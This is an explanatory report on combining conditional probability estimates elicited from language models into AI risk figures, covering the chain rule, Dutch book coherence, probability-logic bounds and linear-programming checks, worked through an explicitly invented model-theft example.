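# Reasoning from conditional risk estimates given by AI systems

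## What a conditional risk estimate is and how an AI system gives one

A conditional risk estimate is a number for how likely a harm, or a step towards one, is if a described condition holds. An example is the estimated probability that someone steals an AI model if its developer releases it. Safety engineers have long combined such numbers into larger risk figures, asking human experts for the numbers that nobody could measure directly. Researchers now also ask language models, the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

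Demand for conditional risk estimates comes largely from people who have to judge AI systems before anything has gone wrong. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe the job as laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each step. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to do this for systemic risks. They also criticize most published work for stopping at measuring what a model can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate. Getting the remaining estimates from human experts is slow. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a three-round expert panel takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A language model is cheap by comparison, and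 an analyst can ask it again whenever the evidence changes.

### A running example

Every number in the following case is invented, for the sake of the arithmetic, and none is a forecast.

- D: a developer releases a model.
- T: someone steals its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which let the thief run it without the developer's controls).
- M: the thief mounts a major attack with it.
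- H: damage exceeds $1 billion.

An analyst asks a language model three questions and gets P(T|D) = 0.1, P(M|D,T) = 0.3 and P(H|D,T,M) = 0.05. The vertical bar means "given" and the comma means "and". Each probability after the first is also conditional on the outcomes before it, so multiplying the three gives the probability that T, M and H are all true, given D.

The conditional probability of B given A is P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, explains this as a change of base, in which A becomes the whole space of possibilities and P(B|A) is the share of it that B takes up. Conditioning on theft therefore means considering only the futures in which somebody steals the weights. If, after a release (D), theft (T) has probability 0.1, and theft and attack (M) together have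 probability 0.03, then P(M|D,T) = 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3.

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability and applying it once per link gives the chain rule, so P(T,M,H|D) = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 670. This product is the path probability. Each link's probability must be conditional on everything earlier in the path. The last number is the chance of huge damage given a release, a theft *and* an attack, so a figure for attacks in general can't replace it.

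Damage can also arrive by other routes, which is where the law of total probability comes in: split the possibilities into cases that don't overlap and leave nothing out, then add up the probability of each case times the probability of H within it. That takes one more invented number. Let H have probability 0.001 after a release in which theft and attack do not both happen. Then P(H|D) = 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.001 = 0.00247. The analyst who multiplied three links and stopped at 0.0015 has answered a narrower question than "how risky is this release?" (How much the links alone can pin down, without the extra number, takes some care to work out.)

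Bayes' rule reverses the direction of a conditional probability: P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B). If huge damage has occurred, the probability that theft and attack preceded it is 0.05 × 0.03 / 0.00247, or about 0.61, even though the probability of such damage given theft and attack is only 0.05.

A probability of 0.1 is formally meaningful even for a model that a developer releases only once. As Peharz points out, the theory requires only that one outcome out of a set occurs and that we don't know which, so the event doesn't have to be repeated. But estimates for one-off events are hard to check.

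### Getting a number out of a language model

An analyst can get a conditional risk estimate from an AI system by asking for one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that asks only for the probability that the model's last answer is correct, and a program then extracts the number from the reply. For a risk question, the analyst states a condition and asks for the probability of an event instead. The wording of the condition matters. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) gave models a supposition ("Suppose Mark is wearing socks") and had them rate an outcome ("His TV will be working") from 0 to 100. Separately, they had the models rate the whole sentence, "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The sentence sounds wrong even though the TV probably works, because socks have nothing to do with it. In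 nearly all their set-ups, which used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024, ratings of the sentence depended on whether the condition supported the outcome as well as on the conditional probability. An analyst who asks how likely it is "that if the weights leak, an attack follows" may therefore get something other than the conditional probability P(M|D,T).

Another method calculates the estimate from word probabilities instead of asking the model to state a number. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A researcher can show the model a claim, ask whether it is true or false, and compute P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). If the model assigns 0.12 to "True" and 0.28 to "False", the result is 0.3. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) derives sets of conditional probabilities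 from the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, without asking the model to state any.

The two methods overlap, since a stated number is itself made of tokens. *ConfTuner* (2025) works with the model's probability distribution over the numbers 0 to 100, from which the "80" in "Confidence: 80%" comes. When a model replies 30, 20 and 40 may have been nearly as probable, and asking again may produce one of those.

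The third source is the model's internal activations, the values its network computes on the way to an answer. Researchers fit a linear probe to these values. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the probe is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are fitted weights, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting w and b takes many examples with known answers. These are easy to get for trivia, but no one has a large set of past model releases labelled by whether they led to billion-dollar damage.

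The methods agree poorly on small, older models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared them on factual and mathematical questions, using five Qwen2.5 models from 2024, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.086) with either a probe or the agreement among repeated answers. Of 15,000 replies on a 0-to-100 scale, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Stated confidence was also inconsistent between scales, as these figures had a correlation of only 0.126 with the confidence the same models stated in five verbal grades.

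*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then checks how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability recovers. The share is over 90% for the best models and much less for weak ones. This fits with the result of Ghosh and colleagues, though the two studies measure different things. It is not settled whether stated numbers or word probabilities are better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that reached opposite conclusions and finds that the ranking can change with how one measures, even on identical answers.

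An analyst can get stated numbers from any model that answers questions, without access to its workings. From here on, these numbers are the main subject, and "estimate" means a stated probability.

### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution satisfies all of them. It is calibrated if the probabilities match frequencies, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% probability happen. Each probability is more accurate the closer it is to the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where lower is better.

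A forecaster who gives 50% to each of a hundred yes-or-no questions is perfectly calibrated if fifty come out yes, but the forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. They also pass a simple coherence check, since 50% for an event and 50% for its opposite add up to 100%. Their Brier score is 0.25, while a forecaster who gives 90% to each event that happens and 10% to each that doesn't gets a better 0.01, despite being slightly miscalibrated (everything at 90% happened). The first forecaster fails stricter coherence checks. Three mutually exclusive outcomes at 50% each add up to 150%, and 50% for theft and 50% for an attack given theft imply 25% for both together, not 50%.

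Something close to this happens with real models. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals of confidence on 842 questions. One was the model's confidence stated in verbal grades, which they converted to calibrated probabilities. These probabilities stayed near the average. They had about half the calibration error of agreement among repeated answers, but also half the power to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the worst Brier score of the three signals.

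For the running example, we mostly cannot check calibration or accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz observe that the probability of an attack succeeding under stated assumptions is a rate, and that any single real event is compatible with a wide range of rates. If the release passes without disaster, we learn almost nothing about whether 0.0015 was right. They instead test similar quantities that have known answers, and check that estimates move sensibly as evidence is added or removed. Coherence gets so much attention partly because checking it requires no outcomes, but it is a weak test. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) calls it "a constraint from within". Links of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 with a direct answer of 0.729 are perfectly coherent, but may be absurd.

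### The Dutch book argument

The classic argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, treats probabilities as prices for bets. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.3 should be willing to buy or sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces its tests of language models with the simplest case, in which exactly one of two outcomes will occur and they are given probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Someone who buys a $100 ticket on each outcome at those prices pays $110 and is certain to get back only $100.

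A bet that represents a conditional probability must be void, with the stake returned, if the condition fails. Suppose the model in the running example gives the same three links as before, but when the analyst asks directly for the probability of both theft and attack after a release, it gives 0.05 instead of the 0.03 that the links imply. If the release has happened, a bookmaker can trade with the model at prices set by these estimates. The bookmaker sells the model a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if there is a theft and an attack. The bookmaker then buys two tickets from the model. One costs $30 and pays $100 if there is an attack, but is void if there is no theft. The other costs $3 and pays $30 if there is a theft.

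| What happens | Theft-and-attack ticket | Attack ticket, void without theft | Theft ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | −$5 | $0 | +$3 | −$2 |
| Theft, no attack | −$5 | +$30 | −$27 | −$2 |
| Theft and attack | +$95 | −$70 | −$27 | −$2 |

The loss is always $2 per $100, the gap between 0.05 and 0.03. This is an instance of a general theorem that prices which break the probability axioms always permit such a book. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that prices which obey the axioms never permit one, given limits on the bets allowed.

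The Dutch book argument has well-known weaknesses as an argument about rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses at length. A person can refuse to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse all the tickets and hand over a sure gain. On the encyclopedia's account, the argument still shows that incoherent probabilities give defective valuations when someone uses them to value options. Ramsey had already objected that such a person's choice would depend on the form in which the options were offered. This is the version worth keeping for a language model that never bets. If a company's rule is to hold back any model with more than a 4% chance of theft and attack, the decision in the example above depends on whether the analyst asked one question or two.

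### Supposing and updating

A user can ask a model to suppose a condition or tell the model that it has happened. The question "Suppose someone steals the weights; how likely is a major attack?" calls for the model's current estimate of P(M|D,T). If the user instead reports, "Someone has stolen the weights," and then asks how likely an attack is, the user is asking for a new estimate of M after that news.

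Under a standard rule called conditionalization, a person who learns A, and nothing stronger, should take the old P(B|A) as the new P(B). There is a Dutch book argument for this too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it applies only to people who plan in advance to break the rule. The "nothing stronger" condition is hard to meet, because news of a theft usually carries other information, such as the fact that somebody noticed it. P(M|D,T) also covers thefts that nobody notices, so it can differ from an estimate made after the news without either being mistaken.

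A prediction based on a reported rate should also depend on how much the listener trusts the source. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a source reports a rate of s, and the listener thinks the source is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative, the listener should predict r × s + (1 − r)/2. With s = 0.3 and r = 0.8, that gives 0.34. If the listener is instead told to *assume* the rate is 0.3, the source's reliability doesn't matter, and the answer should be 0.3.

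Models respond differently to information presented as fact and information presented as something someone said. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) took everyday scenarios, each with a conclusion and a new sentence that makes the conclusion more or less likely, and asked models for estimates with and without the new sentence in separate calls. The sentence was introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Estimates from all 15 model configurations moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of them, the "learned" wording moved the estimate further, by 2 to 9 points. Jhang makes no claim about how large the movements should have been, because the data only include the right direction. Still, an analyst who asks for one conditional estimate with "suppose" and the next with "it has been reported that" is mixing two kinds of number.

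Another option is to do the updating outside the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has a model estimate how well the evidence fits each possibility, calculates the update with Bayes' rule, and compares the result with the model's own revised estimate. The paper acknowledges that nothing guarantees these likelihoods are correctly specified. A condition that someone imposes, such as a decision to release, raises a further problem.

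### Four views and three questions

Some researchers want to train models until the probabilities they give are consistent with each other. Others would use the language model only to estimate individual conditional probabilities and have a separate risk model chain them together. A third group would accept the conditional probabilities a model states, but check them against each other and correct any inconsistencies before using them. Sceptics hold that such numbers cannot support any inference about risk.

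Much of the disagreement is over the evidence on three questions. The first is whether models state conditional probabilities coherently. The second is whether a model that gives 0.3 for an attack given a theft is estimating the quantity the multiplication needs or answering a related question. The third is whether a chain of three estimates is more accurate than asking the model for P(H|D) directly.

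## What may be inferred from a set of conditional probabilities

All four views accept the same arithmetic. A set of conditional probabilities usually gives only a range for the probability an analyst wants, and for some inferences that look natural, the range is the whole interval from 0 to 1. In *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic*, Pfeifer and Kleiter (2006) call a rule of inference informative if its premises can rule out some values for the conclusion's probability. The remaining values are those coherent with the premises, a standard they credit to de Finetti.

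### Two links with different conditions

If 90% of A-cases are B-cases and 90% of B-cases are C-cases, the proportion of A-cases that are C-cases can still be anything from 0 to 100%. For example, suppose there are 1,000 B-cases, of which 900 are C-cases, and ten A-cases, of which nine are B-cases. If those nine are among the 100 B-cases that are not C-cases, and the tenth A-case is not a C-case either, then P(B|A) = 0.9 and P(C|B) = 0.9, but P(C|A) = 0. If the nine are instead among the 900, and the tenth is a C-case, then P(C|A) = 1. Other arrangements give values in between.

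The philosopher Ernest Adams gave an election example in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965). In it, Smith will retire to private life if Brown wins, and Brown will win if Smith dies before the vote. It doesn't follow that Smith will retire if he dies before the vote. Both premises can be highly probable, because Smith's death is an unlikely way for Brown to win and so hardly lowers the probability that Smith retires if Brown wins.

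An analyst can make the same mistake by combining the answers to two separate questions: P(T|D), the chance of theft after this release, and P(M|T), the chance of an attack after the theft of *any* AI model. If thieves mostly steal powerful models and this one is weak, the second number has little bearing on this case. The analyst needs P(M|D,T), the chance of an attack given both this release and a theft. The mistake is easy to miss because people seem to correct it without noticing. *Probability Logic* (Pfeifer, 2019) reports experiments in which people given the two-link problem apparently read the second link as if it included the condition of the first.

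### Links that carry their conditions forward

Once the second link does include the first condition, the range narrows. Let P(B|A) = x and P(C|A,B) = z, and write q for the missing number, P(C|A, not B). By the law of total probability,

P(C|A) = xz + (1 − x)q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, P(C|A) lies between xz and xz + 1 − x. If x and z are both 0.9, the range is 0.81 to 0.91. The same limits apply to P(C) when the first link is an unconditional probability, P(B) = x, and the second is P(C|B) = z, because an unconditional probability is a conditional probability whose condition is certain to hold.

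For a longer chain, we can treat everything before the last link as a single event. Its probability, r, is the product of all the links but the last. If the last link is z, the lower limit is rz and the upper limit is rz + 1 − r. For five links of 0.9, r is 0.656, and the limits are 0.59 and 0.93. For ten such links, the limits are 0.35 and 0.96. *Degradation in probability logic* (Wallmann and Kleiter, 2014) studies this kind of widening in inferences with three or more premises. More premises give a vaguer conclusion here because each new link introduces another way to leave the path, and the links contain no information about what happens after that.

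The width of the range is 1 − r, the probability of leaving the path before the last link. This width is tolerable when every link is 0.9, but chains of risk estimates tend to consist of small probabilities. In the running example, r is the probability of both theft and attack, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the width is 0.97. P(H|D) therefore lies between the path probability, 0.0015, and 0.0015 + 0.97 = 0.9715.

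The three links are therefore much more useful for arguing against the release than for it. They show that the risk is at least 0.15%, but are almost no help in showing that it is below any particular figure. To show that P(H|D) is under 1%, the analyst also needs P(H | D, not both T and M) to be below (0.01 − 0.0015) / 0.97, or about 0.0088. Even if that probability is only 0.001, as assumed earlier, nearly two-fifths of the total risk comes from outside the route the analyst modelled.

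Including more routes can raise the lower limit on the probability of damage, but adding their probabilities can overstate it. Suppose the same damage could also come from someone misusing the model through the developer's own service, and this second route has a path probability of 0.002. If the two routes can't both occur, the probability of damage by one or the other is 0.0015 + 0.002 = 0.0035. If they can, the sum may count some futures twice, and we can conclude only that the probability is between 0.002 and 0.0035.

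The links themselves may be uncertain, and one way to express this is to give each as a range. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend stating the limits of one's knowledge in this form, for instance a chance of "between 25% and 50%" where an evaluator might have said 40%. Let the chance of theft be 0.05 to 0.2, of attack given theft 0.1 to 0.5, and of huge damage given both 0.02 to 0.1. The path probability is then anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundredfold spread from ranges that don't look extravagant. The upper limit on P(H|D) becomes 0.9955. Oddly, that figure uses the *lowest* values for theft and attack, because they leave the most probability off the path, where the estimates put no cap on damage. (How errors in individual estimates grow along a chain is a separate matter, which depends on how accurate the estimates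 are.)

### Adding a condition

An estimate of P(H|A) does not limit P(H|A,J), where J is some further fact. In another of Adams's election examples, Smith will retire if Brown wins, but not if Brown wins and Smith has died. Researchers call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion as well as add to it.

An estimate of how likely a jailbreak is (a trick that gets the model to ignore its safeguards) can narrow the range of possible risk if one is discovered. Suppose a different invented release, A, has a 1% chance of the same billion-dollar damage, H, and a 5% chance that a jailbreak is discovered, J. Then P(H|A) = 0.01 and P(J|A) = 0.05. Out of 10,000 such releases, 100 lead to damage and 500 have a jailbreak. If all 100 damaging releases are among those 500, P(H|A,J) is 100/500 = 0.2, its highest possible value. If none are, it is zero.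 *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* (Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo, 2015) gives the general rule. If P(C|A) = x and P(B|A) = y, then P(C|A,B) is at most x/y, or 1 if x is at least y. It is at least (x + y − 1)/y, or zero if x + y is no more than 1.

If an AI system estimates a 1% risk of damage and a 5% chance of a jailbreak, the risk of damage given a jailbreak could be as high as 20%. The rarer the condition, the less the overall estimate limits the risk under that condition. If the chance of a jailbreak were 1% or less, damage given a jailbreak could be certain without contradicting the 1% estimate. This makes it hard to reuse an estimate after an incident, because incidents tend to be rare.

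A smaller mistake is to assume that if two conditions give the same risk, joining them with "or" must give that risk too. The chance of damage could be 1% if a developer has weak passwords and 1% if it has a disloyal employee, but almost 2% if it has at least one of the two. Suppose 9,900 developers have both problems and no damage, 100 have only weak passwords, 100 have only a disloyal employee, and damage occurs at all of these last 200. Each separate figure is then 100/10,000, and the figure for "at least one" is 200/10,100.

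### Turning a conditional round

People often infer "if not B, probably not A" from "if A, probably B". Logicians call this contraposition, and it is not valid for probabilities. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, of which 990 passed a safety test. Of these, 980 turn out harmless and ten cause harm. The other ten failed, but their developers fixed them before release, so they cause no harm. The probability of no harm given a pass is 980/990, about 0.99. An investigator who sees harm might conclude that the model had probably failed its test, but all ten harmful models had passed.

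*On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) confirms that any pair of values for the two conditionals is coherent. It adds that contraposition does work when the first conditional has probability exactly 1 and both conditions have positive probability. If no model that passes can cause harm, then a harmful model must have failed. This inference is not guaranteed at 0.99, so an analyst who rounds 0.99 to 1 can reach the wrong conclusion with apparent certainty.

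Bayes' rule is the proper way to reverse a conditional probability, and it requires the overall probability of the outcome. In the running example, the probability that theft and attack preceded the damage could be calculated as 0.61 only because the example included a figure for damage by other routes. With the three links alone, that probability could be anywhere from about 0.0015 (0.0015/0.9715) to 1.

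### How uncertainty adds up

The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability. If a conclusion follows logically from a set of premises, its uncertainty is at most the sum of theirs. This rule is usually named after Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Patrick Suppes in 1966. Because the argument is valid, at least one premise must be false whenever the conclusion is false. The probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each is false.

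Consider a developer's argument that its release will not lead to billion-dollar damage. All three premises are conditional on the release, and the numbers are again invented:

- Nobody will steal the weights (0.9).
- Nobody will misuse the model through the developer's own service (0.98).
- Without theft or such misuse, the release will not lead to the damage (0.97, where the claim counts as true in any future that has theft, misuse or no damage).

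The uncertainties add up to 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.15, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.85. This bound does not require the premises to be independent, but it is loose because it allows for the possibility that every theft ends in disaster.

Adams and Levine point out that an argument from two, three or four highly probable premises can't lead to a highly improbable conclusion, but an argument from very many can. The standard example is a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose has a probability of 0.999. Together, the 1,000 claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. A safety argument that rests on a long list of claims that are each reassuring on their own has the same weakness.

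If an argument contains irrelevant or redundant premises, the sum overstates the uncertainty, and a refinement by Adams and Levine corrects for this. In the encyclopedia's example, the conclusion requires p and at least one of q and r. These have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11 and 2/11, and an irrelevant fourth premise has an uncertainty of 4/11. The sum is 9/11, which is too high to be of much use. Dropping the irrelevant premise reduces it to 5/11. Counting q and r at half weight, because the conclusion still holds if only one of them is false, reduces it to 3/11. The same discount applies to backup safeguards, even if their failures are correlated.

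### Which patterns obey the rule

In elementary logic, "if A then B" means "either not A, or B". The probability of that statement is a different quantity from P(B|A). In the running example, the probability that there is either no theft or no attack is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, while the probability of no attack *given* a theft is 0.7. The first figure is high mainly because theft is unlikely. Someone who concludes from the 0.97 that an attack is unlikely even if the weights leak has confused the two.

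*Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) compares inference from certain premises with inference from probable ones. For claims without conditionals, the same inferences are sound in both cases. With conditionals, some inferences are sound only if the premises are certain, such as the inference from "A or B" to "if not A, then B". What ordinary speakers mean by "if" is a separate question, and it matters when the conditional comes from a language model.

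Under Adams's standard for conditionals, making the premises probable enough must bring the conclusion's probability as close to 1 as one likes. The table applies several inference patterns to premises each with probability 0.9. Pfeifer and Kleiter give formulas for most of the patterns, and the results for the rest follow from the definitions.

| Premises, each 0.9 | Conclusion | Range | Meets Adams's standard |
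|---|---|---|---|
| B given A; C given A and B | C given A | 0.81 to 0.91 | Yes |
| B given A; C given A | B and C, given A | 0.80 to 0.90 | Yes |
| B given A; C given A | C given A and B | 0.89 to 1 | Yes |
| C given A; C given B | C given "A or B" | 0.82 to 0.95 | Yes |
| B given A; not B | Not A | 0.89 to 1 | Yes |
| B given A; C given B | C given A | 0 to 1 | No |
| C given A | C given A and B | 0 to 1 | No |
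| B given A | Not A, given not B | 0 to 1 | No |
| A or B | B given not A | 0 to 0.9 | No |
| B given A; not A | Not B | 0.01 to 0.91 | No |

Wherever the answer is yes, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.2, the sum of the uncertainties of two premises at 0.9. AI researchers working on default reasoning, which uses rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly", found the same patterns. The first four rows, with a few trivial additions, are the core of a set of rules they call System P. *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, a paper from this research, gives another proof of Adams's account of which inferences are sound.

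The last row has the form of a common argument for safety: disaster is likely if the weights leak, they won't leak, so there will be no disaster. The premises narrow the range slightly, but making them more probable doesn't help. If both were certain, the conclusion could have any probability, for the same reason that a small path probability doesn't imply a small total risk.

### Screening off and independence

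Analysts usually want a single figure, so they add assumptions. One is that B screens off A from C, meaning that once we know B is true, learning A doesn't change the probability of C, so P(C|A,B) = P(C|B). The chain with mismatched conditions lacked this assumption. With it, P(B|A) = 0.9 and P(C|B) = 0.9 again put P(C|A) between 0.81 and 0.91. If the absence of B also screens off A from C, then P(C|A, not B) = P(C|not B), and an estimate of P(C|not B) gives a single value for P(C|A).

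In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) makes an assumption of this type when he updates on uncertain evidence. He assumes that the evidence affects a conclusion S only through S₀, the claim it is evidence for. The new probability of S is then the average of P(S|S₀) and P(S|not S₀), weighted by the new probabilities of S₀ and not S₀. If an attack has a probability of 0.3 given a theft and 0.01 otherwise, and a suspicious log entry raises the probability of theft to 0.6, the new probability of an attack is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.184. If the log entry also shows that the intruder was unusually skilled, it affects the probability of an attack directly, and the formula doesn't apply.

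Whether B screens off A is a claim about the world, and no amount of coherence among the other estimates can establish it. There is, however, a weaker premise that rescues part of the mismatched chain. Gilio and colleagues add an estimate of t = P(A|A or B), the share that A-cases make up of all cases with A or B. With P(B|A) = y and P(C|B) = x, they show that P(C|A) is at least

xy − (1 − t)(1 − x)/t,

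or zero if that is negative. Counting makes it plausible. Suppose there are 200 cases with A or B, of which 100 are A, so t is 0.5. If y is 0.9, then 90 of the A-cases are B, and there are 190 B-cases in all. If x is 0.9, just 19 of these are exceptions, cases of B without C. Even if every exception is an A-case, 71 A-cases are C, and the formula gives the same 0.71. In the earlier counterexample t was only 10/1,001, and the exceptions had ample room to hold the nine A-cases that were B. With both links at 0.9, the bound is above zero only when t is above about 0.11. A single release is a tiny part of the record of model thefts, so in practice an analyst who borrows P(M|T) from that record has to defend the screening-off assumption itself.

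Another common assumption is that events are independent. If P(B|A) = x and P(C|A) = y, the probability of both, given A, lies between x + y − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of x and y. If B and C are independent given A, it is exactly xy, as Pfeifer and Kleiter note. For two events at 0.9, assuming independence makes little difference, since the range is 0.8 to 0.9 and the product is 0.81. At low probabilities it matters a lot. Suppose each of three safeguards fails with probability 0.1. Under independence, all three fail together with probability 0.001. Without that assumption, the probability could be as high as 0.1, a hundred times greater, if the same weakness causes every failure.

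In the running example, suppose the analyst asks for the chance of theft given release (0.1) and then for the chance of an attack with stolen weights, again given release rather than given theft (0.3). These answers contradict each other, because an attack with stolen weights requires a theft. If the second question is about attacks by any means, the answers are coherent, but the probability of both a theft and an attack could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Multiplying the answers to get 0.03 assumes that theft doesn't change the chance of an attack, which is hard to believe.

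### Checking a whole set at once

The rules so far apply to a few estimates at a time. With a general method, we can check whether any set of estimates is contradictory and calculate the tightest range for any further probability. George Boole posed the problem in the 1850s, and Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 that linear programming solves it. Linear programming is a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum when the unknowns must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Nilsson brought the approach to AI.

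The first step is to list every possible case. After release D, theft, attack and damage can each happen or not, which makes eight cases. Let p₁ to p₈ be their probabilities:

| | Attack, damage | Attack, no damage | No attack, damage | No attack, no damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
| No theft | p₅ | p₆ | p₇ | p₈ |

(In this table an attack is a major attack by any means.) Each estimate then becomes an equation. A conditional probability is a ratio, but multiplying through by the probability of its condition makes it linear:

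- P(T|D) = 0.1 becomes p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 0.1.
- P(M|D,T) = 0.3 becomes p₁ + p₂ = 0.3 × (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄).
- P(H|D,T,M) = 0.05 becomes p₁ = 0.05 × (p₁ + p₂).

The eight numbers must also add up to 1, and none can be negative. The probability of damage is p₁ + p₃ + p₅ + p₇. The equations fix p₁ at 0.0015 but do not fix the other three terms. Setting those terms to zero gives the minimum of 0.0015. For the maximum, damage occurs in all cases of theft without attack (0.07) and in all cases without theft (0.9), which gives 0.0015 + 0.07 + 0.9 = 0.9715, as before.

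A new estimate contradicts the existing ones if adding it leaves the linear system with no solution. The estimates in the Dutch book example contradict each other because they require p₁ + p₂ to equal both 0.05 and 0.03. More generally, as Pfeifer describes, a set of estimates avoids a Dutch book exactly when the corresponding linear system has a solution.

The test is lenient when applied to direct estimates of the final harm. Suppose the model that gave the three links also gives 0.02 when asked directly for P(H|D). That is about 13 times the path probability, but the estimates are consistent if the probability of damage when theft and attack don't both occur is about 0.019. Any direct estimate from 0.0015 to 0.9715 is coherent with the three links. If the model has also given 0.001 for that off-path probability, the only coherent direct estimate is 0.00247, so 0.02 fails. Comparing a chain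 with a direct estimate therefore tests coherence fully only if someone has also asked the model about the cases off the path. This report covers measures of incoherence later, with the methods of repair.

If the quantity of interest is itself a conditional probability, the quantity to minimize or maximize is a ratio. This ratio becomes an ordinary sum if the probabilities are rescaled so that the cases that meet the condition add up to 1 and the others take whatever values the equations imply.

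Nilsson describes the same test geometrically. He represents each possible case as a list of ones and zeros, showing which claims are true in it, and treats the list as a point in space. The coherent sets of probabilities are exactly the weighted averages of these points, which fill a solid with flat sides. Incoherent estimates lie outside the solid. If coherent estimates leave the probability of a further claim undetermined, its possible values lie along the part of a straight line that is inside the solid. In ordinary logic a valid conclusion is true whenever its premises are, but Nilsson notes that in the probabilistic version one should expect only bounds on the conclusion's probability.

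### Cost, and the temptation to fill the gap

The number of cases doubles with each added event. Three events have eight cases, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. In 1986 Nilsson considered the method impractical at about a dozen sentences. Modern computers handle a dozen easily, and solvers can often avoid listing every case, but according to the encyclopedia, the computation still quickly becomes unfeasible in real applications. Chains like the running example are small enough for this not to matter. For a risk model with fifty interacting events, people normally assume that many of the events are independent so that they can split the problem into manageable parts. Even then, exact calculation is hard in most kinds of probabilistic model, as Peharz points out.

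Nilsson also describes a way to replace the range with one number, which is to use the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the estimates. This distribution is the most evenly spread and so adds the least information. In the running example, it gives damage a 50% chance in each situation that the estimates don't cover. The result is P(H|D) = 0.0015 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.4865, or nearly even odds of billion-dollar damage from a release. This is implausibly high because the method treats "damage" and "no damage" as equally likely by default. Reporting the wide range would at least make it obvious that an estimate is missing.

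### Conditions with probability zero

The ratio P(A and B)/P(A) is undefined when P(A) is zero. This matters in practice because language models do give estimates of "0%", and an analyst may still want to know what would follow if the event happened. An event with zero probability isn't necessarily impossible. A perfectly sharp dart that hits a board must land on some exact point, even though the probability of hitting any given point is zero.

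One convention sets P(B|A) to 1 whenever P(A) is zero. According to *Entailment in Probability of Thresholded Generalizations* (2013), Adams adopted this convention in papers of 1966 and 1986 but not in his 1975 book. Pfeifer relays Angelo Gilio's objection that the convention also sets P(not B|A) to 1, so the two probabilities add up to 2 when they should add up to 1.

De Finetti's successors, among them Gilio, Giulianella Coletti and Romano Scozzafava, instead take conditional probability as basic. They treat it as the price of a conditional bet, like the one in the Dutch book example. Such a bet makes sense even if the bettor gives the condition probability zero. On this approach, P(B|A) and P(not B|A) add up to 1 unless A is a logical contradiction, when neither is defined.

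The simple linear test needs a correction to account for this. Suppose a model gives theft a probability of zero, an attack given theft 0.3, and no attack given theft also 0.3. The last two estimates are incoherent, but each becomes an equation with zero on both sides, so they pass the test. The corrected test works in layers, first solving the whole system to identify the conditions that have zero probability in every solution. It then tests the estimates that depend on those conditions again by themselves, as if one of the conditions had come true. Gilio and colleagues use an algorithm of this form, which repeats the process if the second round turns up more zeros. In the example, the second round covers only futures with a theft, where 0.3 and 0.3 should add up to 1 but don't.

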